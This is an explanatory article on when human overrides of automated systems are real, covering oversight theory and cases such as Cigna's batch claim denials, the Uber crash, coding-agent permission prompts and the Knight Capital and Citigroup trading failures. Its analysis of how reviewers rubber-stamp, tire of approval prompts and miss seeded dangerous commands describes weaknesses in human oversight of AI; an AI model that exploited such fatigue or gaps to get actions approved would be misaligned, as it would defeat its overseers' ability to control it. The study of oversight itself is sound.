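# When a human override is real: time, information, permission and protection from penalty

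## What a human override is and what it takes for one to work

A human override is a person's act of refusing, stopping or reversing what an automated process recommends or does. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, each with its own level of support. The advisers who met the jobseekers had formal authority to change the result. However, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, reports that many advisers had too much work and too little training to use that authority, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

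The Polish advisers had a formal override, meaning one that exists in a policy, a law or an interface, whether or not anyone can use it. A real override is one that the person can use in time, with enough knowledge, with permission and without being punished. Benefits offices, hospitals, insurers, employers, trading firms and AI companies all rely on some sort of override, and legislators in many countries now demand them, so it matters how often formal overrides are also real.

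### Refusing, stopping and reversing

A person can override a system by refusing its recommendation, stopping a process while it is running, or reversing an act that has already taken effect. A doctor might set aside a suggested diagnosis, a factory worker might hit the red button on a robot, and an agency might cancel a debt notice it has sent. The EU's AI Act covers all three. Its Article 14, reprinted in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025), requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

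Refusal, stopping and reversal make different demands. Refusal is usually the least demanding because nothing has happened yet, though the person then needs an answer of their own. A stop affects everyone who depends on the process. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. Nobody then dares to stop the system, even though the shutdown mechanism works. Reversal comes after the harm has begun. Many data protection laws give people a right to ask for human intervention once a machine has decided about them. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, objects that this puts the burden on the person already harmed, who may not know of the right or have the means to use it, and who may wait a long time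 for a remedy.

### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop must approve each output before it takes effect, while a human on the loop watches the system act by itself and may intervene. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. They illustrate the difference with an older scale of automation. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. The two levels differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If the reviewer (the person who checks individual outputs) goes home sick, cases that need approval build up in a backlog, whereas cases with only a veto window all go through.

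One person can be both in the loop and on the loop. In Baum and Laux's example, the driver confirms each lane change but the car chooses the route by itself, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates in-the-loop control as the strongest arrangement, and also the slowest. It warns that when the volume of cases is high, this control decays into rubber-stamping, where people routinely approve outputs without assessing them. A person who rubber-stamps can still be in the loop. For Baum and Laux, a compulsory sign-off remains a gate however routine it becomes, because the output cannot take effect without it. "In the loop" describes a person's position in a chain of causes, so an organisation can fill that position with someone who never reads a file.

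Automation bias is a different problem from rubber-stamping, although the two often occur together. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. More time would help a clerk whose impossible quota may lead him to approve files he knows he hasn't read. It may do little for a conscientious clerk who reads the whole file but may still let the machine's verdict influence how he interprets it. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify the system.

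### The four conditions of Sterz and colleagues

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), who come from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, set out what an overseer needs. They start from the view that oversight is mainly meant to reduce risk, and derive four conditions from it.

*Causal power* means the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much power is enough depends on the setting. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report faults to the supplier.

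*Epistemic access* means that the person has "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". They need to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do, but their knowledge need not be perfect.

*Self-control* means that the person can choose any course of action open to them and follow it through. Severe lack of sleep can remove it. So can a job, such as monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander.

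*Fitting intentions* means that the person wants to do what the role is for. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overwrites the results of highly ranked applicants of colour. Such a person lacks fitting intentions, though they may have full power, knowledge and self-control.

In discussing causal power, they also warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to let a person influence the system. Examples are a broken stop button and an action that the workplace ignores by default. They distinguish these from real but unattractive options, such as halting a whole production line for fun.

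Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. They therefore equate effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this account, a reviewer who lacked the power, knowledge or self-control to prevent an error was not morally responsible for it, whatever their formal role. Sterz and colleagues caution against applying this conclusion to legal responsibility, and they allow that several parties, including the organisation that deploys the system, can be responsible for the same risk at once.

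The definition is useful in practice because it lists four separate things an investigator can check when oversight has failed. It is arguably close to a truism, since a person who can avert a risk, knows how and wants to will generally do so. Words like "sufficient" and "fitting" are deliberately vague, because different settings call for different amounts of power and knowledge, but they leave the hard judgement to whoever applies them.

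### Time, information, permission and protection from penalty

Someone who runs a claims department would probably ask more mundane questions: whether reviewers have the time and the facts, whether they are allowed to say no, and what happens to them if they do. These questions overlap with the four conditions but don't match them exactly.

| Practical condition | Nearest condition in Sterz and colleagues | Where the fit is loose |
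|---|---|---|
| Time | Epistemic access; causal power too when the window is very short | They treat time pressure as something that weakens the conditions, not as a condition itself |
| Information | Epistemic access | Facts on a screen do not guarantee that the reviewer notices what they mean |
| Permission | Causal power | A manager's ban may leave the button in working order |
| Protection from penalty | Fitting intentions | A frightened reviewer may have perfectly good intentions |
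| No counterpart | Self-control | Tiredness and boredom can defeat a reviewer who has all four practical conditions |

Penalty is the hardest of these to classify. Suppose a clerk can stop a payment but expects to lose her job if she does. By the standard of Sterz and colleagues, the option is unattractive but real, because the payment would stop. Her problem must then lie in her intentions, and they discuss a similar case under that heading. Overseers who must file a report after each override may let a doubtful output pass because they expect to have no good explanation. This classification treats a problem the employer created as a problem with the reviewer's intentions.

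Other sources place protection from penalty elsewhere. The EDPS adopts the four conditions but recasts self-control as "agency", which it says operators can exercise only if they do not fear consequences from their organisation for overriding. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* places it under authority, which it defines as requiring that an override not harm the operator's career under a metric that counts cases handled. Wherever the theory places it, keeping penalty separate from permission is useful in practice, because a manager can permit overrides in a policy and then penalise them in a performance review.

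The practical list is also incomplete. It leaves out malice and conflicts of role. For example, a personnel manager may have to invite only the best candidates while also watching for unfairness in how the software ranks them.

### The override as a chain

A reviewer has to get through these conditions one after another, which makes it possible to put rough numbers on them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. The person must be able to get, detect and interpret the relevant signs, must have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and must have an intervention that is feasible at that moment. A simpler version has four links:

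P(stop) = P(time) × P(notice | time) × P(permitted | time, notice) × P(willing | time, notice, permitted)

The vertical bar means "given that". For example, the willingness term is the chance that a reviewer acts, counting only cases where they had time, saw the error and had permission to change it.

As an illustration, a reviewer might have time to look at 90% of wrong outputs, notice the error in 70% of those, have permission to act on 80% of the errors noticed, and be willing to act on half of those. The override would then stop about 25% of wrong outputs (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.252), even though three of the four rates are at least 70%.

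Suppose the organisation can make only one improvement. Better screens and training might raise noticing from 0.7 to 0.9, which would bring the total to about 32%. Full permission in every case would bring it to just under 32%. Protecting staff who object might raise willingness from 0.5 to 0.9, which would bring the total to about 45%. The total can never exceed the lowest of the four probabilities, so while willingness stays at 0.5, no amount of training or software will take it past one half. Even if all four were 0.9, the total would be only 66%.

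Each term in the formula is conditional on the ones before it, so the links need not be independent. But the comparison of remedies assumes that improving one link leaves the others unchanged, which is doubtful because reviewers who know that their objections lead nowhere have little reason to look hard. If protection from penalty also raised the probability of noticing to 0.8, the total would be about 52%.

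More seriously, the chain counts only the wrong outputs that people stop, and omits the correct ones that they spoil. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and reviewers catch and correct 25% of them, they fix about 13. If they also spoil 2% of the 950 correct outputs, they add 19 errors, and the office ends up with more mistakes than it would have had without them. In this example, the reviewers break even if they spoil a little over 1.3% of the correct outputs.

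### The case against relying on overrides

Harmful overrides of that kind are central to Green's criticism of human oversight, which is the most thorough case against it. He surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms. Most of the research he reviews suggests that people cannot do so reliably. They are poor at telling when an algorithm is right, so they reject good advice and accept bad advice. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions had full authority to depart from risk scores and often did, frequently to detain defendants whom the tool recommended for release. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.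 Explaining the algorithm's reasoning did not solve these problems, and in some experiments it made people trust wrong recommendations more.

Green thinks that ineffective human oversight does damage, because the presence of a human makes a flawed system look acceptable. One of his examples is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, so long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, its use needs a better defence than the presence of a judge.

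Oversight rules also shift blame downwards. After Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the software blamed the officers who had used it. So did the police chief, whose department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department's leaders had decided to use it, and no reviewer could have made that a good decision.

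Green's evidence is limited because he was writing in 2021 and much of his material concerns risk scores and experiments with simulated decisions. He also records an exception, in which staff who screened child welfare calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors. Sterz and colleagues cite the same research and describe the overall findings as mixed. This is enough to reject the claim that people can never oversee an algorithm, but not enough to presume that they usually can.

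The best answer to Green is that the conditions for a working override can be specified, and that an organisation can then test whether they hold. Langer and colleagues describe two ways of doing so. An auditor can work through a checklist that asks, say, whether a stop button exists and whether staff have had training. This is cheap, and the Polish employment offices would have passed any checklist that asked only whether advisers had authority to change a category. Or researchers can have overseers monitor the system for a set period and record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when they should and override correctly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests figures that an organisation could collect as it goes along:

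- the median time a review takes, compared with the time available;
- the share of seeded errors (known wrong outputs placed among real ones) that reviewers catch;
- the override rate, meaning the share of outputs that people reject or change, set against the machine's measured error rate;
- the time it takes to halt the system in a drill.

That work argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing its output, even if the process is documented as a review. These figures don't show directly that anyone kept quiet out of fear. But if a team caught most seeded errors in exercises and changed almost nothing in live work, it would be reasonable to ask why.

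Langer and colleagues expect good tests of oversight to be expensive and their results to transfer badly between settings. For a requirement like fairness, there may also be no agreed right answer to score people against. Still, Green is closer to this position than his title suggests. He would keep the human, but he wants agencies to run experiments before they adopt an algorithm, first with laypeople and then with the practitioners who will use it. He also wants agencies to presume that oversight is ineffective until the evidence shows otherwise.

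Part of Green's argument holds however well reviewers perform in tests. Perfect reviewers would make an unjust system harder to oppose, because its defenders could point to how well the checks worked. Even a reviewer who catches every false match doesn't settle whether the police should be scanning faces at all. Green would leave that question to the public or an elected body, which would have to approve the agency's written case before the system went into use.

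## Time to look, decide and act

An organisation can work out how long its reviewers have for each case before any of them opens a file. If R reviewers each spend H hours a day on N cases, then on average

time per case = R × H ÷ N

Suppose a benefits office receives 6,000 machine decisions a day and a proper check takes four minutes. Checking every decision would take 400 hours a day. After breaks, meetings and training, a reviewer might have six hours left for cases, so the office would need about 67 reviewers. If it has ten, each reviewer can spend only 36 seconds on a case.

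Review time can fall to 36 seconds per case without anyone choosing that figure. The office might have started with 900 cases a day, which ten reviewers can check at four minutes each, and then extended the software to more kinds of claim without changing the staff, the manual or the sign-off screen. The time per case would then fall by 85%. The reviewers could keep to four minutes and let a backlog build up, but claimants and managers would notice the backlog within days, whereas the records don't show whether a review was hasty or careful.

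The average also doesn't show that disagreeing with the machine takes longer than agreeing. A reviewer can agree in one click, but to disagree she has to find the fault, write down a reason and perhaps ring someone. If that takes ten minutes, a reviewer who rejects 5% of her 600 daily cases spends five hours on 30 rejections. She then has an hour for the other 570, or about six seconds each. To finish the day's cases, she has to approve nearly all of them, whatever she thinks of the software.

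### Reviews that last seconds

In 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported how doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, refused payment for tests and treatments. An algorithm checked each claim against a list, known as PXDX, of the procedures Cigna accepted for each diagnosis. Mismatches went to the company's medical directors, who could reject them in batches with an electronic signature, without opening a patient's file. According to internal documents, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 denials over two months of 2022. That adds up to about 100 hours, whereas four minutes per claim would have taken 20,000 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how fast they cleared these cases.

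Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and it denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said the reviews came after treatment, so nobody lost care. It declined to give further details. Former Cigna doctors told the reporters that the counts in the documents were denials.

Unlike the benefits office, which ran short of time, Cigna designed its process from the start so that doctors would not look at the cases they rejected. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that reviewing each rejection by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more medical directors.

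Content moderators, who judge posts that users or software have flagged, have had a little longer. Nick Hopkins reported in the *Guardian* in 2017 that Facebook's moderators often had about ten seconds to make a decision. Facebook had announced that month that it would add 3,000 reviewers to its existing 4,500. If the number of flagged posts had stayed the same, the additional reviewers would have raised the time per decision to about 17 seconds.

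### How people use advice in a hurry

Nobody can weigh a medical claim in 1.2 seconds. It is harder to judge whether half a minute or so is enough, because a reviewer can read something in that time. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports two online experiments in roughly this range. Participants played doctors who used a set of logical rules to pick a medicine for sick aliens. Software recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Participants under time pressure saw a clock count down a recommended 60 seconds per alien, but they could continue after it ran out. The researchers measured over-reliance, defined as the share of the software's wrong or inferior answers that the participant also gave.

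In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed blocks of five minutes. Among those who saw the recommendation before answering, over-reliance was 51% in untimed blocks and 56% in timed ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). People also kept up their faster pace when they moved from a timed block to an untimed one, which made the comparison less clear. The second experiment therefore had each of 316 people work either timed or untimed for a full 20 minutes. This time, over-reliance on recommendations shown first was higher under time pressure, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008).

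Time pressure hardly changed average scores. In the first experiment, people who saw the recommendation first scored 0.74 out of 1 without time pressure and 0.72 with it, and the pressure saved them nine seconds per alien. A manager who looked only at those numbers could miss the harm of hurrying people, because the software was usually right and people could rely on it more and still score well. The harm occurs in the cases where the software is wrong, which are the ones a reviewer is there to catch.

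Time pressure affects experts too. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. A timer ran for half the images. The experts relied more on the AI when the timer was running. Confirmation bias, meaning here that an expert accepts a wrong AI estimate because it matches their own mistake, weakened under time pressure, although the researchers had expected it to strengthen. Perhaps hurried experts rely on the AI whether or not it agrees with them.

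Extra minutes don't guarantee better judgement either. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), time pressure made people use advice less appropriately and slightly lowered their accuracy, apparently because they rushed. Other participants, who stood to lose money, spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the advice, but still used it less well than people under no such threat.

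These effects are modest and come mostly from puzzles and small groups, and none of the participants had to clear 600 cases by evening. They make it reasonable to expect some loss of judgement at 36 seconds a case, but the benefits office can't use them to estimate how much.

### Long watches with nothing to do

People also miss things when they have plenty of time. On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The operator in the driver's seat, who was there to take over in such a case, had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably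 have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and described it as a typical effect of automation complacency, the decline in attention that occurs when a machine nearly always works. They also criticised Uber because it could review its operators' behaviour afterwards but rarely did, and had made the problem worse by cutting the crew of each car from two people to one.

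A longer time limit would not have helped this operator, who had one car to watch and no queue. She might have benefited from a shorter shift, a second person, a camera that tracked her gaze, or a car that alerted her when it needed help. The EDPS points out, however, that a system may register high uncertainty and still have no mechanism for handing over to a person. The person watching must then spot the problem unprompted, perhaps after hours in which nothing has gone wrong.

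Overloaded reviewers need fewer cases, but bored reviewers may need more to do. An employer probably won't help either group by treating the problem as a lack of diligence.

### Approving what a coding agent does

Programmers who use coding agents, AI systems that write and run code largely on their own, can face overload and monotony at once. The agent asks for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day, and almost every request is harmless. Anthropic, which makes one such agent, reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of these requests. That rate alone is little evidence of careless review, since a perfect reviewer might approve just as many.

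Anthropic also had a research vendor run a test with seeded errors. The vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome of this comparison, because it published the results to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where a disaster would not have harmed them. Programmers with their own files at stake may be more careful. Low stakes don't so easily explain the decline within sessions, because the stakes were low from the first prompt. But the testers who clicked fastest may also have been the ones who reached 50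 prompts, which could explain some of the decline.

Other evidence suggests that many people have stopped reading such prompts. In a small study reported in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants read them carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these choices, warns against taking repeated approval as a sign of trust when it may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver. But users reject 39% of the plans that Anthropic's agent proposes. A plan gives them something to judge, although they may reject one over taste rather than danger. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a summary of another Anthropic study, reports that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. At least some of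 them have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent, and are still paying attention.

### When output doubles

The volume of finished code is a problem for whoever checks it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally check before someone merges it. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the monthly average per developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

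The company's total volume grew 3.1 times, because more people were contributing, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. The load on each reviewer therefore doubled. He and colleagues report these changes over the period:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written comment by a person | about 39% | about 21% |
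| A review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged in the end | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Across the company, the number of pull requests with a written human comment grew by about two-thirds (3.1 × 21 ÷ 39 ≈ 1.7), but their share of all pull requests fell by about half.

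He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it drifted from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change did not rise. These results count against a sudden collapse in quality, and He and colleagues claim no more than that. They don't show that the missing reviews were unnecessary. A merge rate can't measure quality if the people and tools that decide on merging have become more lenient, and a count of reverts misses bad changes that nobody notices or that someone patches instead. The researchers also looked for extra repairs in the week after an AI-written change and found no clear sign of them, but they could not trace a repair to the file that needed it. All these measures could miss a security hole or convoluted code that slows down the next team. Planting known faults among the pull requests would test the reviewers more directly.

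Before the surge, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with a written human review took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Waiting times for all pull requests together did recover, because more and more of them were merged without a written human review.

Reviewers seem to check AI-written code at least as carefully as a colleague's. At this company, AI-written changes attracted about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) likewise found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments than human ones, although they merged faster. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations,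 the human review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-assisted work. This gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for much of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) also found that most of the pull requests that people and AI produced together in open-source projects closed without explicit review. On balance, the quantity of code looks like a bigger threat to review than deference to AI.

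### What it costs to buy time

The obvious remedy is to hire more reviewers. The benefits office would need 57 more, and still more each time the software took on new work, so a staffing rule has to set a ratio of reviewers to cases rather than a fixed headcount. He et al. advise companies to plan review capacity along with output, set targets for how much people review and how deeply, and decide in advance which changes may go through without human review.

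Sometimes proper review costs more than the decision is worth. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to its PXDX list. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and a doctor look at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. At that cost, the refusals would save money only if nobody examined the claims. Until then Cigna had paid every claim for the test without review. An insurer that can't afford to check its refusals can always do the same, but it will then pay for some tests that patients didn't need, which Muney says the list was meant to prevent.

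A minimum review time is easy to enforce, because software can keep the approve button grey for four minutes, but it works only if the office also hires people or reduces the number of cases. Ten reviewers who spend four minutes on each case finish 900 a day, and the other 5,100 join a backlog. A reviewer can also wait for the button without thinking about the case. It may be better to have reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. In the second experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people under time pressure who answered first over-relied on the software less than people who saw its advice first. Answering first takes longer, however. In the first experiment, with the clock running, it took 56 seconds per alien, compared with 39 when people saw the advice first.

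The office could instead check a random sample of 900 cases properly and let the rest through. If 5% of the 6,000 decisions are wrong, there are 300 errors a day, and the sample would contain about 45 of them. Reviewers who spot 70% of the errors in front of them would catch about 32. They would catch as many by skimming all 6,000 cases if they spotted just over one error in ten, so sampling may not stop more errors than skimming does. It also doesn't help people whose cases were decided wrongly but fell outside the sample. But the office would learn how often the software fails. If careful checkers found 45 errors in 900 cases, the true error rate would probably lie between 3.6% and 6.4%, which is precise enough to show whether the software is getting much worse.

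Reviewers catch more errors if they know where to look. If the 900 riskiest cases contained half of all the errors, the same people would catch about 105 a day. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check 82 student answers that an AI had graded, about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades. But someone has to know those weaknesses already, and new kinds of error will turn up in cases nobody thought risky.

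Coding tools use another method to reduce the number of decisions people must review. They run an agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where its commands can do only limited damage, so it needn't ask before each one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that this cuts permission requests by 84%, but adds that the protection depends on someone setting up the boundary correctly. The same cut would leave the benefits office with 960 cases a day, giving its ten reviewers nearly four minutes for each. A benefits decision can't go in a sandbox, but an office could let awards through without review and have its reviewers check only refusals, if it was willing to pay some claims by mistake.

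Delaying the effect of a decision doesn't give reviewers more hours. If 6,000 cases arrive every day and the staff can properly check 900, 5,100 of each day's cases will still be unchecked when a week's delay runs out. A delay is useful when cases come in bursts, because reviewers can catch up in the quiet spells. It also gives the people affected a chance to object, but few do. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal against a PXDX denial. According to federal data cited by PBS, customers appealed about 0.2% of the more than 49 million denials that American health insurers issued in 2021. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed over a $350 blood test and won, but the outside reviewer's decision came seven months after the test.

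A delay also holds up correct decisions. If 5% of decisions are wrong, 19 people wait for every one whose case needs correcting, and some of them may be waiting for rent money. In other settings even a short wait would defeat the purpose of the system, as with trading programs that place and cancel orders in a fraction of a second.

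## Systems that act faster than people can respond

A faulty trading program can make thousands of trades before anyone has read a line about it on a screen. The harm it does depends on how fast it causes harm and how long people take to stop it:

harm before the stop = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act)

Detection ends when someone learns that something is wrong, the decision ends when someone orders a halt, and the action ends when the system has stopped. Suppose a program loses $1 million a minute. If its owners take four minutes to notice, five to agree on a halt and one to carry it out, they lose $10 million. An alarm that sounds within five seconds would save almost $4 million, while a faster stop button could save at most $1 million.

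We can use the same relation to identify cases where people are always too slow. If the firm can survive a loss of only $2 million, it has two minutes to stop the program. If its staff can't notice the problem, decide and act in that time even in good conditions, the firm has to slow the program down, cap its possible losses or have another machine stop it.

The formula assumes a constant rate of harm. If the rate doubles every ten minutes instead, stopping ten minutes sooner cuts the total harm by at least half. The formula also assumes that harm ends when the system stops, which wasn't true at Knight Capital.

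### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software sent large numbers of unwanted orders to the market for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight agreed to without admitting or denying the findings.

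The fault was in the program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. The program still contained the code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped Power Peg from sending more small orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

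In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it used the same setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last one. Knight didn't require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the missing copy.

The first signs of trouble came at 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, when an internal system began sending emails that named the order program and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight staff received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC found that a procedure for monitoring them could have prevented the event.

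When the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth activated Power Peg, which no longer counted filled orders and so kept sending small orders no matter how many the exchanges had already filled. The faulty code processed 212 customer orders, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of about 1,500 a second.

Senior staff saw large positions building up in an internal account as soon as the market opened. But the screen they were watching raised no alarms, didn't show the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the new ones came from. Knight had no procedure for halting the order program when it malfunctioned, so its technology team looked for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the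 seven servers that were working correctly, and incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

Knight's staff spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do, because they tried to find the cause before they cut the connection. A standing instruction to disconnect before investigating would have let them act without a diagnosis. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

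An automatic limit would have been faster still. The internal account had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own, a total more than 3,300 times the limit. These positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so enforcing the limit would have stopped the orders in about a second. Such a low limit might also have stopped ordinary trading, since the account had other uses, but even a $200 million limit would have taken effect in less than a minute and a half.

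The $10 million a minute is an average, and partly an artefact of when the loss occurred. Knight realised the loss on positions it still held when the orders stopped. A stop button would have prevented new trades but could not have undone the 4 million trades already made.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, most of the delay in responding to a mistaken order at Citigroup's London trading arm came before anyone knew that something was wrong. A trader meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of their value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined the firm £27.8 million in its *Final Notice* (2024), which describes what happened next.

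The trader checked the size of the order but looked at only one field. A price feed was down, so the software had used a default price of −1, and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields showed the correct total.

The software then displayed 711 warnings in a single window, with 18 visible at a time. According to the Bank of England, 65 of them were hard blocks, which no trader could override. The trader could dismiss the other 646 together without scrolling down to read them, and did so. One warning should have shown the basket's total value, but it showed only a message that market data was missing. The trader then clicked OK on a final window that showed a total of about $196 billion, the amount left after the hard blocks had removed the rest.

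| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | The desk that monitors these orders hands over to another desk because of staff leave |
| 08:56:40 | Orders start to reach the trading algorithm, which produces 284 alerts within six seconds |
| 09:07 | The trader notices an unexpected position in a separate risk system |
| 09:10:30 | The trader cancels the order after several attempts |
| 09:31 | A second monitoring team emails the desk that is covering for the first |

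The firm took more than ten minutes to detect the problem, about three-quarters of the time the order was live. Alerts had reached people almost at once, but the desk on cover normally watched orders from outside clients and didn't pass the alerts on. While prices fell, its staff answered clients' questions, rang other trading desks and searched the newswires for an explanation. They did not at first connect the fall with an order from their own firm.

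Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake, about $100 million a minute, and lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sale. Automatic controls limited the damage by blocking or suspending about $418 billion of the $444 billion, or 94%. The algorithm also split its orders into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day, so in 14 minutes it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it received. If it had sent everything to the market at once, there might have been little left for the trader to cancel.

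The FCA considered a hard block on the total value of a basket the most important missing control. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and the London desk added one eleven days after the error, set at $4 billion. That limit would have stopped the $444 billion basket before any of it reached the market. But it is nearly 70 times the size of the intended trade, so it would not stop an order ten times too large. People or tighter warnings have to catch errors of that size, and a warning is unlikely to work if it appears with 710 others.

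### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

A machine automatically halted trading during the "flash crash" on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. A fund manager had set a program to sell a large number of E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a summary of the official findings, reports that the manager sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. Buyers became scarce, and by 2:45:28 standing orders to buy a large fund that follows the same index had fallen to a quarter of their morning level.

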